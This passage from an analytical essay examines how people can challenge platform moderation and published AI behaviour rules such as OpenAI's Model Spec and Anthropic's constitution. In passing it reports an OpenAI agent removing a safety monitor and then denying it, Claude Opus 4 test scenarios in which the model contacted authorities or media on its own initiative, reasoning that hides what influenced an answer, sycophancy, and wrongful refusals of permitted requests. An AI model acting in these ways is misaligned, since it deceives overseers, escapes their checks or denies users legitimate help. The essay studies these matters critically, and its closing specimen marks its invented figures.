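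One of the Board's first rulings, in January 2021, concerned a user who had posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, to compare its sentiment with Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations but did not tell the user which rule it had broken. The Board learned that moderators followed an instruction, missing from the public rules, to treat any quotation attributed to a dangerous individual as support unless the user explicitly stated another intention. If the user had known this, adding a sentence of context might have prevented the removal.

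This user's complaint exposed a hidden rule that had affected many other people. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post and recommended that it always tell users which specific rule it is enforcing. The company replied that it had fixed the mistake that kept this user from being told. It later added to its public policy that people who mention dangerous individuals must make their intention clear, and it began giving English-speaking users more detail about breaches of its hate speech rules.

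In March 2024 the Board challenged Meta's justification for a rule about the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word always expressed praise. It removed more content for this word than for any other single word or phrase. Meta had asked the Board for advice after reconsidering the rule internally without reaching agreement.

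The Board answered that *shaheed* has several meanings and that people also use it in news reports and academic discussion. Meta's assumption was therefore false for many of the posts it removed. The Board recommended removing such posts only if they contained a further sign of violence or broke another rule. In July 2024 Meta agreed to stop removing posts for the word alone and to look for signs of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

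Meta had applied its rule correctly, so a user whose post contained *shaheed* could not have won this argument under Article 21 by showing that the rule was misapplied. Someone had to know the assumption behind the rule and produce evidence about how people use the word. The fish smokers in *Nova Scotia* were in a similar position, but a court could refuse to enforce the fish rule when the agency failed to answer them. Meta could have rejected the Board's advice and kept its rule. The arrangement is also voluntary, and Meta chose to ask the Board about this rule.

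### Do explanations help people appeal?

The platform figures don't show whether better reasons lead to better appeals, because users who received clear explanations may differ from the others in other ways. An ideal experiment would give randomly chosen users different explanations and compare how many appealed, what they argued and how often they won, but the main studies of the subject tested something else.

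In a 2019 study, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert examined 32 million Reddit posts. They found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed, and that explanations by software worked about as well as those by human moderators. These findings suggest that explanations help people follow rules, but offer little evidence about whether they help people show that a removal was wrong.

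In an online experiment in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways of appealing an automated moderation decision with having no appeal at all. None of the appeal options made participants see the decision as fairer or more accountable, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, the use of automation and the goal of moderating content. Perceptions are a weak measure of an appeal system, since an appeal can correct a mistake without improving anyone's view of the platform. But the written appeals suggest that some people want to contest the rules, which a complaint about one post rarely allows.

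According to Sullivan and colleagues, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019 that recreated the conditions of content moderation. The platform's decisions became more accurate when complainants could take a dispute to an outside body whose rulings bound the platform. This result depended on a fee arrangement in which complainants paid a noticeable fee to bring a dispute and, if they won, the platform refunded it and paid the dispute body. The European Commission used this model in its first draft of the Digital Services Act. The final law made the rulings non-binding and the user's fee optional, and none of the dispute bodies now charges one. The experiment therefore supports a stronger system than the one Europe has.

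The European figures show that reasons can help people challenge decisions even without an independent body to hear the challenge. Platforms reversed millions of their own decisions without any outsider's involvement, often after giving rather generic reasons, though the law required them to consider each complaint. For ordinary mistakes, such as software that overlooks the blurring in a photo, a second look by the same company can be enough.

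An outside body matters more when the company stands by its decision or when the rule itself is the problem. Yet its independence achieves little if the company ignores the result. Meta and TikTok are subject to the same law, and User Rights hears disputes about both, but TikTok's users are about ten times as likely to get what they want. The comparison is rough because the two companies' cases may differ, but a gap that large suggests that the company's willingness to send the evidence and act on the ruling matters a great deal. However, Meta changed the *shaheed* rule on the advice of a board that could not force it to, so a duty to respond publicly is sometimes enough.

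These procedures may not help people who disagree with how an AI model behaves. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brings it under stricter supervision. But Article 17 covers restrictions on what users post, so someone whose question ChatGPT refuses to answer would apparently have no right under it to a statement of reasons.

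## Published rules for AI models: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

Someone whose question ChatGPT refuses to answer may have no legal right to an explanation, but she can look up the rules that ChatGPT should follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish their *AI behavior rules*, a developer's general instructions on what its model should do, refuse or prefer. These rules resemble the FDA's rule for smoked fish more than a minister's decision about one prisoner. An outsider who wants to challenge a rule therefore needs to know the evidence behind it and the alternatives the developer rejected, as well as its wording.

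### How each company explains its rules

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the current one on October 29, 2026. The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the root rules at the top, but a user can change the guidelines at the bottom just by the way she writes. In one example from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever else she writes. In another, it should usually roast a user who asks it to, because the rule against abuse ranks below her request.

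In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It put many of its reasons in an overview and in marked blocks, separate from the instructions to the model. Some of these reasons are open to dispute. For example, OpenAI lets developers who build products on its models restrict their users heavily, trusting that developers who go too far "will be less competitive in an open market". This prediction about customers seems doubtful for someone who has to use the chatbot her employer or benefits office has chosen.

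OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience and warns human readers that the text favors precision over accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe the constitution as an 84-page document that aims to instil values in Claude by discussing the reasons for them.

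A reason can be useful to Claude but of little use to a critic. Claude needs to understand a rule's purpose to apply the rule to new situations. A critic also needs evidence that the rule achieves that purpose, which Anthropic has less cause to include when addressing Claude. But in the constitution Anthropic explains its rules at greater length than most rule-makers do, and it sometimes admits a rule's drawbacks.

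Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. These accounts show roughly who took part, but not who settled a particular dispute or what the losing side argued.

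OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec and a list of changes online. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) told readers to follow updates there because OpenAI would not write a blog post about each one. The list makes it much easier to see what changed than why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found that a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions had dropped from root level to user level. The entry he quotes reads "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle" and gives no reason.

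Mowshowitz regretted the change, although an AI model he consulted answered that it made no practical difference. OpenAI may have made the change because it also saw no practical difference, or because it wanted users to be able to tell an AI agent to be less cautious about side effects. A critic would answer the first reason by finding a case where the change matters, and the second by showing that users would misuse that ability.

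Anthropic used its constitution for some time before the public could read it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Until then, people who disliked something about Claude's behavior were in much the same position as the Facebook user who broke an unpublished instruction about quotations from Nazis.

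The published texts are still incomplete. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the public Model Spec might leave out some details but was fully consistent with how the company intended its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones.

### A bug or a feature

OpenAI's main argument for publishing the Model Spec is that it lets readers judge whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature". Suppose ChatGPT lectures a user on ethics when she asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The Model Spec uses this example and classifies the lecture as a violation. She can complain that the model broke its own rule, as the Czech photographer did about Facebook's removal of his photo. If the Model Spec required the lecture, she would have to argue that the rule was wrong.

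This only works if people don't mistake the text for a description of what the model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version. In March, the company explained why such gaps occur. It usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behavior by accident, and it never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

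When training makes a model's behavior depart from the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug, but it may respond by changing either the model or the Spec. A user who proves that the model is breaking a rule could therefore see OpenAI rewrite the rule. Something similar happened to the managers in *Chenery*, who defeated the SEC's first reason for its order, only for the SEC to issue the same order again for a new reason.

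In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well six OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses. One of the six, GPT-5 Thinking, also scored every response, including its own, from 1 to 7 for compliance. It scored each response five times, and the researchers counted the response as compliant if the median score was 6 or 7.

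| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though Guo and Wolfe note that they judged older models partly by rules written after those models were trained. They also advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight rules by importance or how often they come up. The test uses simple everyday requests and leaves out images, tasks in which the model acts on its own, and users who try to trick it.

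The test is also too coarse for someone who wants to dispute one rule, because it has between two and three conversations per clause. If a model breaks a rule one time in ten, it has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of passing three independent conversations about that rule.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 percent for compliance with OpenAI's rules. The model did worse on some important rules, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Claude's constitution. Its higher score doesn't show that Claude behaves better, because the two models were scored on different rules, and a company could raise its score by adopting easier ones.

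### Asking the public

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than a thousand people to rank different answers a model might give to the same request, then had GPT-5 Thinking rank them according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reported that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

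OpenAI used these disagreements to draft possible changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them. It declined to let the model write tailored political content on request, citing the risk of large-scale individualized targeting and its own cautious approach. It agreed in principle with a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, but held it back to do more research and product work first.

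OpenAI went further than the FDA did in 1970, when the agency never replied to the suggestion about nitrite. People who wanted tailored political content learned that OpenAI had considered the idea and roughly why it had refused. OpenAI did not object to erotica itself, so people who wanted it learned that they should ask about the unfinished work.

But ranking answers is a poor way to examine the facts behind a rule. A participant's ranking can show that she prefers a tailored campaign letter to a refusal, but not how much harm such letters do. The fish smokers, by contrast, could have commented on the FDA's tests if they had seen them. The 80 percent figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledged that other interpretations could produce different rankings.

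### The rule on political manipulation

The rule against tailored political content combines a factual claim with a trade-off. In its "red-line principles" of October 2025, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in October 2026. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also contained a more specific rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that users and developers cannot override.

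The specific rule allows the model to write persuasive political content for a broad audience, but not to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to manipulate them. OpenAI explained that it was balancing the value of political speech against the danger that AI would reduce trust or enable individualized manipulation on a large scale. It added that it was still refining its approach.

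Suppose a nurses' union asks a model for a leaflet telling nurses why they should vote for a candidate who promises more hospital staff. The leaflet would appeal to a particular group but doesn't seem manipulative. If the model refuses, the union can use the published text to argue that the model misapplied the rule. That alone is a substantial benefit of publication. But if OpenAI replied that it considers any tailoring too risky, the union would have to challenge the reason for the rule.

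The evidence is mixed for the factual claim that tailoring makes AI-written persuasion considerably more dangerous. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were about 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalization added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with information, increased the effect much more.

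If the larger study is right, a campaign can ask for fact-filled arguments aimed at everyone and get most of the benefit without breaking the rule. The rule would then restrict the union's leaflet and prevent little manipulation. OpenAI could answer that even a small effect matters in a close election, or that tailored messages do other damage, such as leaving opponents unable to see them and reply. OpenAI doesn't say in its short explanation which of these claims it relies on or what evidence it has. Unlike outsiders, the company can presumably see how political campaigns use its models.

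The explanation also doesn't discuss milder measures, such as allowing tailored content for a few groups at a time but not for thousands of individuals. OpenAI's answer to the participants in its 2025 exercise mentions large-scale targeting, and limiting the scale would seem to address that concern directly. Such a limit might not work, for example because a campaign could open many accounts and keep each one below the limit.

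An obvious objection is that well-funded campaigns already pay consultants to tailor their messages, so refusing to help mainly disadvantages small groups like the union. OpenAI might reply that cheap tailoring would help large campaigns even more. Readers can't tell from the rule whether OpenAI has considered the objection.

### Claude and whistleblowing

Anthropic's constitution gives unusually frank reasons for its rule on reporting wrongdoing to outsiders. If a company uses Claude to process its accounts and Claude finds what looks like a large fraud, Claude may raise the matter with the people it is working for, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel if someone with authority has given it one. But the constitution says that, for now, Claude should basically rule out reporting the fraud to outsiders without authorization.

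Askell and colleagues give three reasons for the rule. They don't think Claude's judgment about such cases is good enough yet, the stakes of a mistake are high, and society has not developed ways to handle reports from an AI. They also accept that it may prevent Claude from doing what an exemplary human professional would do.

A critic can see from these reasons what to dispute. Someone who thinks Claude's judgment is now good enough can build test cases, some with real fraud and some with innocent explanations, and count Claude's mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's testing, had already described test scenarios in which the model contacted authorities or the media on its own initiative.

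The critic would still need to know how low the error rate must be. In an invented example, Claude handles 10 million sets of business documents, of which 100 contain serious fraud. It recognizes 90 of the frauds and wrongly suspects fraud in one of every 10,000 innocent sets. It would make about 1,000 false reports along with the 90 true ones, so roughly 92 percent of its accusations would be false. For half of them to be true, it could wrongly suspect only about one in every 111,000 innocent sets, and a test with a few hundred examples could not show that its error rate was that low.

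This arithmetic favors Anthropic's rule, but it depends on numbers the constitution does not give. If Claude saw mostly documents that somebody had already flagged as suspicious, fraud would be much more common among them and far fewer of its reports would be false. A critic could argue for an exception for such documents. Anthropic has not stated what level of accuracy would lead it to change the rule, although the words "for now" imply that some level would.

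The third reason is harder to test but easier to act on, because a regulator that wanted such reports could create an office to receive and check them before anyone suffered harm. Anthropic would then have to withdraw this reason or explain why the office was not enough.

The constitution covers the alternatives better than OpenAI's rule does, because it sets out what Claude may do instead of going to outsiders. It contains less about some of the people the rule affects. The victims of the fraud probably don't use Claude, and they would have no way of knowing that it had noticed anything.

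### Where to complain

OpenAI invites comments through a feedback form and publishes the source text of the Model Spec in an online repository. In October 2026 it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance struck in the new version. OpenAI reports that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can also rate an answer and add a comment, which works well for reporting bugs but poorly for arguing against a rule.

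OpenAI did not promise to answer objections in either its 2025 announcement or its March 2026 account. Meta, by contrast, has promised to respond publicly when its Oversight Board recommends changing a rule. If someone objects to the Model Spec and the text stays the same, she can't tell whether she persuaded OpenAI, OpenAI rejected her argument for a good reason, or nobody read it.

She may also complain to the wrong company. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI writes the Model Spec and trains the models, while developers direct their own applications within the Spec's limits. Users often can't see a developer's instructions. When a chatbot on a bank's website refuses to discuss mortgages, the refusal may come from the bank's instructions, in which case objecting to the Model Spec would achieve nothing.

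There are no settled standards for published rules for AI models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such rules, but that "little independent guidance exists for writing them".

### A lawsuit over changed rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. In an amended complaint in October, they cited successive versions of the company's rules as evidence that OpenAI had weakened its protections.

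According to the complaint, guidelines from 2022 instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. The first Model Spec, in May 2024, instead instructed it to stay in the conversation, give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and point them to crisis services. In February 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and covered them with a less strict instruction to take care in risky situations. The parents allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT.

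In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

OpenAI had published the successive versions of the Model Spec, so the parents could allege specifically what had changed and when, even before the company handed over any internal documents. Publication therefore helped them in some of the ways that disclosure helped John Pierson. But the wording doesn't show why OpenAI changed the rules, and the parents have to find out through a lawsuit. The company may have thought that a flat refusal could leave someone in crisis alone, which is a serious argument for continuing the conversation. It may instead have wanted longer conversations, or it may have had both reasons. If OpenAI had published its reasons and the advice behind them in 2024, experts on suicide prevention could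 have disputed them at once.

Even if the parents show that the new rules were worse, they must still connect those rules to what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI's models may not change their behavior when it changes a rule. This problem did not arise with the minimum term, since a prisoner whose term the minister set at 20 years served 20 years. The rules of May 2024 told the model to encourage users to seek support. Any response that failed to do this would have broken the published rule, and the fault might then lie mainly in the training.

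### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to give reasons when they change certain rules. Since the law took effect in January 2026, each of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

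A list of AI behavior rules is separate from a safety framework. OpenAI distinguishes its Preparedness Framework, which covers risks from powerful capabilities and the safeguards against them, from its Model Spec, which covers how models should behave across a wide range of situations. OpenAI could therefore rewrite its rule on political manipulation without having to justify the change under SB 53. But if its framework relied on a rule against helping with biological weapons as a safeguard, OpenAI might have to justify weakening that rule, because doing so could amount to a material change to the framework.

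Even where the law applies, it gives outsiders less than the court required in *Nova Scotia*. The developer can publish its justification after the change and does not have to invite comments or answer them. It also does not have to publish all the evidence for the change, and it can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Still, a duty to justify changes would have been useful in the disputes over side effects and self-harm. OpenAI could also, with little effort, add a sentence of explanation to each important entry in its list of changes.

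### Asking the model why it refused

A user who wants to know why ChatGPT refused her request will probably ask ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages this to some extent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, reports that the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it uses memories and other context. It suggests that teams check this by asking the model why it personalized an answer.

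The model's reply is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its earlier answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

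Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

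These experiments did not involve refusals, and they used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But the underlying problem persists. Constantin mentions that in October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Users of ChatGPT also see less than these researchers did. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI explained that it hides its models' written reasoning from users, except perhaps as a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain rule-breaking content and partly for competitive reasons. The competitive rationale resembles the trade-secret argument that credit agencies made.

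Suppose the nurses' union asks ChatGPT why it would not write the leaflet, and the model replies that OpenAI prohibits targeted political manipulation. That could be correct, but the refusal could also come from a developer's instruction that the union can't see, or from training that made the model avoid anything involving elections. In either case, the model might still cite the published rule because it is the most familiar explanation. The union would then argue against a rule that had nothing to do with the refusal.

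The union can learn more by changing the request. If the model refuses 45 times out of 50 when the leaflet is for nurses, but only 3 times out of 50 when the same text is for all voters, naming the group makes the difference. The union has tested this counterfactual explanation itself, so it doesn't have to trust the model's account. The test doesn't show whether the refusals came from OpenAI's rule, a developer's instruction or an accidental habit from training. The union could repeat it outside the developer's application to see whether the developer's instruction was responsible, but only OpenAI has the training data and internal tools needed to look further.

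## What reasons for an AI behavior rule must contain to be open to challenge

A nurses' union that wanted OpenAI to drop its rule on political manipulation would need more than the rule's wording. In each of the earlier cases, someone lacked the information needed to make a particular argument, so those cases suggest what else the union would need.

| Case | Hidden information | Challenge it blocked | Disclosure required | What could stay secret |
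|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doody* | Judges' advice and the minister's reasons | Arguing for a shorter term, detecting errors | Gist of the advice before the decision, reasons for departing from it | The advice itself |
| *Chenery* | The policy ground that lawyers offered later | Answering that ground with evidence | A ground the agency itself adopted | Officials' private thinking, without strong signs of bad faith |
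| *Nova Scotia* | Research, and whether the FDA thought the rule commercially feasible | Criticizing the tests, proposing a milder rule | Data in time for comment, answers to major objections | Trade secrets, national security information |
| *Kadi* and *ZZ* | Grounds and evidence | Rebutting the allegations | Specific reasons, or at least their essence | Evidence that would endanger security |
| Houston teachers | Software and other teachers' data | Checking a score | Enough to show any error, or no dismissals based on the score | The software |
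| Austrian credit check | How the agency assessed the customer | Contesting the refusal | An understandable account of the method actually applied | Details that a court or regulator agrees to protect |
| Platform removals | The clause applied, or the assumption behind it | Showing that a post complied, disputing the rule | Facts, clause and ways to complain | The reasons for the rule |
| AI behavior rules | Evidence and rejected alternatives | Disputing the rule | Almost none | Almost everything except what the developer chooses to publish |

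In nearly all of these disputes, the person affected was entitled to something specific that she could answer, and a good reason for withholding one document did not justify withholding everything else. The courts disagreed about when disclosure was due. The prisoners and the fish smokers had to receive it before the decision, but the EU could freeze Kadi's money first and explain afterwards, because he might otherwise have moved it. For AI rules, this suggests publishing the reasons before a rule takes effect unless the delay would cause harm.

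The courts also required different amounts of detail, from brief conclusions in *Porter* to enough information to check a score in Houston. The Houston and Austrian cases differ on whether an organization may keep relying on a secret method.

Whether private developers owe anyone such reasons is a separate question that these cases do not settle.

### The rule, its interpretation and the model's conduct

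Suppose ChatGPT refuses to write a union leaflet asking nurses to vote for a candidate who promises more hospital staff. The union could face any of three problems, and it needs different information for each.

The model may have broken the rule. If the leaflet was addressed to all voters, OpenAI's published text permits it, and the union is challenging how the model behaved in one conversation. The union needs the wording of the rule, the version that applied that day, a copy of the conversation, and confirmation that no hidden instruction from another company caused the refusal. Research on political persuasion would be irrelevant to this challenge.

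If the leaflet was addressed to nurses, the dispute may be about how to interpret the rule. The rule forbids manipulating a group by exploiting its characteristics, and the union could argue that mentioning hospital staffing to nurses is not exploitation. To argue this well, the union needs to know the rule's purpose, some borderline examples, and how OpenAI has answered similar questions.

Vague rules make such disputes common. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five open-source models apply the same rules to 1,000 user conversations and measured how much they disagreed. One rule it lists, adapted from Anthropic's, requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Two careful readers could disagree about whether that rule permits writing the leaflet.

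OpenAI's staff have an advantage here over the union, which has only the text of the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's account of its public survey, mentions that the company's researchers had access to the spec's "gold-standard intended interpretation" during internal review. If OpenAI published short notes on how its reviewers resolve unclear cases, outsiders could at least argue from the same precedents.

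Finally, the union may accept that the rule covers its leaflet and that the model applied it correctly, but think the rule is wrong. To challenge the rule itself, the union needs to know OpenAI's evidence, the alternatives OpenAI rejected and the trade-off it made. The rule's wording and the conversation won't help with this, just as they wouldn't have helped anyone challenge Meta's rule on *shaheed*.

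### Eleven things to include

A statement of reasons should begin with the exact text of the rule, its scope, its version and its date. The Facebook user who posted the false Goebbels quotation broke an instruction that only moderators could read. CK, the Austrian customer, seems to have received an explanation of a different assessment from the one that led to her being refused. Scope matters because a developer may train different models on different rules. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that Claude's constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military, where ethical concerns matter most. Someone who disputes the behavior of one of those models therefore cannot rely on the constitution.

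The developer should also say who made the decision and under what authority. In *Overton Park*, residents suspected that the Secretary had gone along with the city council instead of deciding for himself, and in *Anderson* the Lords held that a minister could not set minimum terms at all. No statute assigns AI behavior rules to a particular department of OpenAI, so a critic would rarely win by showing that the wrong person decided, but she needs to know who can change the rule.

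The reasons must also state the rule's purpose, because a rule can be improper even if it works. Heylens, the football trainer, could not tell whether the French authorities were protecting standards or protecting French trainers. An AI company might similarly present a commercially motivated rule as a safety measure. OpenAI has committed not to optimize its models' responses for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit users, and a critic could compare a rule's stated purpose with that commitment.

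If a rule depends on factual claims, the developer should publish them with the evidence. The fish smokers in *Nova Scotia* noticed the enormous spore doses only after seeing the FDA's tests, so a summary of the results would not have been enough. If the developer has no good evidence, it should say that it is relying on judgment, so that critics know a modest study might change its mind.

A developer should list the serious alternatives to a rule that it rejected and explain why it rejected them. In *State Farm*, the auto safety agency never explained why it had not just required airbags. A developer can't discuss every conceivable option, but it could reasonably cover those it already uses elsewhere, those its own staff proposed, and those that many outsiders have suggested.

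A developer should explain the trade-off behind a rule separately from the facts, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the rule. Judge Gurfein wanted the FDA to disclose whether it was knowingly sacrificing the whitefish trade. A developer should likewise say who loses from its rule and why it accepts that loss. OpenAI has found that its own staff can often agree once they "write down the tradeoffs precisely enough that disagreements become concrete", and outsiders would benefit from reading what they wrote.

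The developer should reply to the main objections. The FDA failed to do this when the company warned that high temperatures would ruin its fish. The task is manageable because the *Porter* standard requires reasons only on the main disputed points.

Under the *Chenery* requirement, a developer should give its reasons whenever it changes a rule, and stand by them. The developer could adopt a better reason later, but only by publishing a new version with a new date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that current practice is uneven. In December 2025 the company explained new principles for teenagers by saying that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and stronger real-world support. In August 2026 it announced that it had clarified how models should handle false premises, but did not explain what had been wrong with the old guidance.

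AI rules also need test results, because a model may not follow its rule. The union needs to know how often the model writes prohibited political content and how often it refuses permitted content, which an average across all rules doesn't show. The number of tests affects how precise these rates are. If a model wrongly refuses 10 percent of permitted requests, a test of 500 independent requests will usually find a rate between about 7 and 13 percent. *SpecEval* notes that OpenAI revealed more about how it evaluates its models' behavior after a 2025 incident involving sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users. The case of the Houston teachers, who could not check their scores at all, shows why people need this information before something goes wrong.

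If the developer withholds anything, it should describe what it is withholding, explain why, and name an outsider who has seen it. *ZZ* supports giving at least the essence of the grounds even when the evidence must stay secret. The judges in that case could read the secret evidence, and a model developer would need to appoint someone independent to play a similar role.

Finally, people need to know where to object, what standard will apply, and when they will get an answer. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users how to challenge a removal, and Meta normally has 60 days to respond to its Oversight Board. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adds that silence should not count as a refusal. Otherwise a company could reject an objection by ignoring it.

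### A specimen for OpenAI's rule

The following statement, which OpenAI did not write, shows how these items could fit on one page. Its first two sentences paraphrase OpenAI's rule on political manipulation. The rest is hypothetical, and invented evidence is marked.

> The assistant may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, but it must not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate their political views. This prohibition covers any appeal for votes addressed to a named group. Version 3 of the rule applies to all general-access models from March 1, 2027. Our model behavior board adopted it under powers delegated by the chief executive. Its purpose is to stop campaigns manipulating voters with messages that opponents never see and cannot answer. In our trial of 6,000 adults, tailored messages changed opinions by 4 points more than general ones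 (invented). The data are online. We rejected a limit of three groups per account because campaigns could open more accounts. Small organizations lose legitimate help under the rule, but we consider hidden manipulation worse. The main objection is that rich campaigns already hire consultants. We reply that cheap tailoring would greatly increase the practice. Version 2 allowed appeals to occupations, but we ended this after 40 networks of fake accounts exploited it (invented). In tests, the model refused 96 percent of 500 prohibited requests and 11 percent of 500 permitted ones (invented). We have withheld our methods for detecting fake accounts because publishing them would help people evade detection, but an independent auditor has checked them (invented). Anyone may send an objection to a panel that did not draft the rule. The panel considers whether a factual claim is wrong, a workable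 alternative would restrict less, or another rule conflicts with this one, and it answers within 60 days. If it upholds an objection, the board must revise the rule or adopt new reasons.

### Three challenges to the specimen

**A false premise.** A statistician examines the trial for the union and finds that the tailored messages contained 12 factual claims on average, and the general messages 7. In the general messages, each additional claim was associated with another 0.7 points of opinion change. The five extra claims could therefore account for 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 of the 4 points, leaving half a point for the tailoring. The large 2025 study of AI persuasion also found that personalization added little.

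OpenAI might reply that a tailored message works by choosing the facts that suit its audience, so the two effects cannot be neatly separated. That would be a reasonable argument, and it would give the panel a definite question to decide. The union can cite the published study against OpenAI's actual explanation, but that explanation contains no specific claim to refute. OpenAI mentions both individualized manipulation and loss of trust, so if the union showed that tailoring adds little persuasive power, OpenAI could answer that it was mainly worried about trust, and the challenge would stall.

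**A neglected alternative.** In the specimen, OpenAI rejects a limit per account because campaigns could open more accounts. The union proposes a limit for each verified organization instead, so opening more accounts would not raise a campaign's limit. OpenAI might have a good answer, for example that checking identities is expensive or would require collecting sensitive information about political groups. But it would have to give that answer, and the union could then point to existing public registers of unions and charities.

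OpenAI's actual explanation doesn't mention milder measures. The union would probably suggest the simpler limit per account, which OpenAI may already have considered and rejected. If so, the union would lose its challenge without learning what it needed to fix.

If OpenAI forbids tailored appeals for votes because opponents cannot answer them, the union can object that this is inconsistent with another rule and ask why its model helps companies tailor appeals for cigarettes. The Model Spec tells the model to help with a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification. Such a plan would normally identify likely customers and ways to appeal to them. Health campaigners may never see the resulting advertisements, just as a candidate may never see a rival's tailored leaflets.

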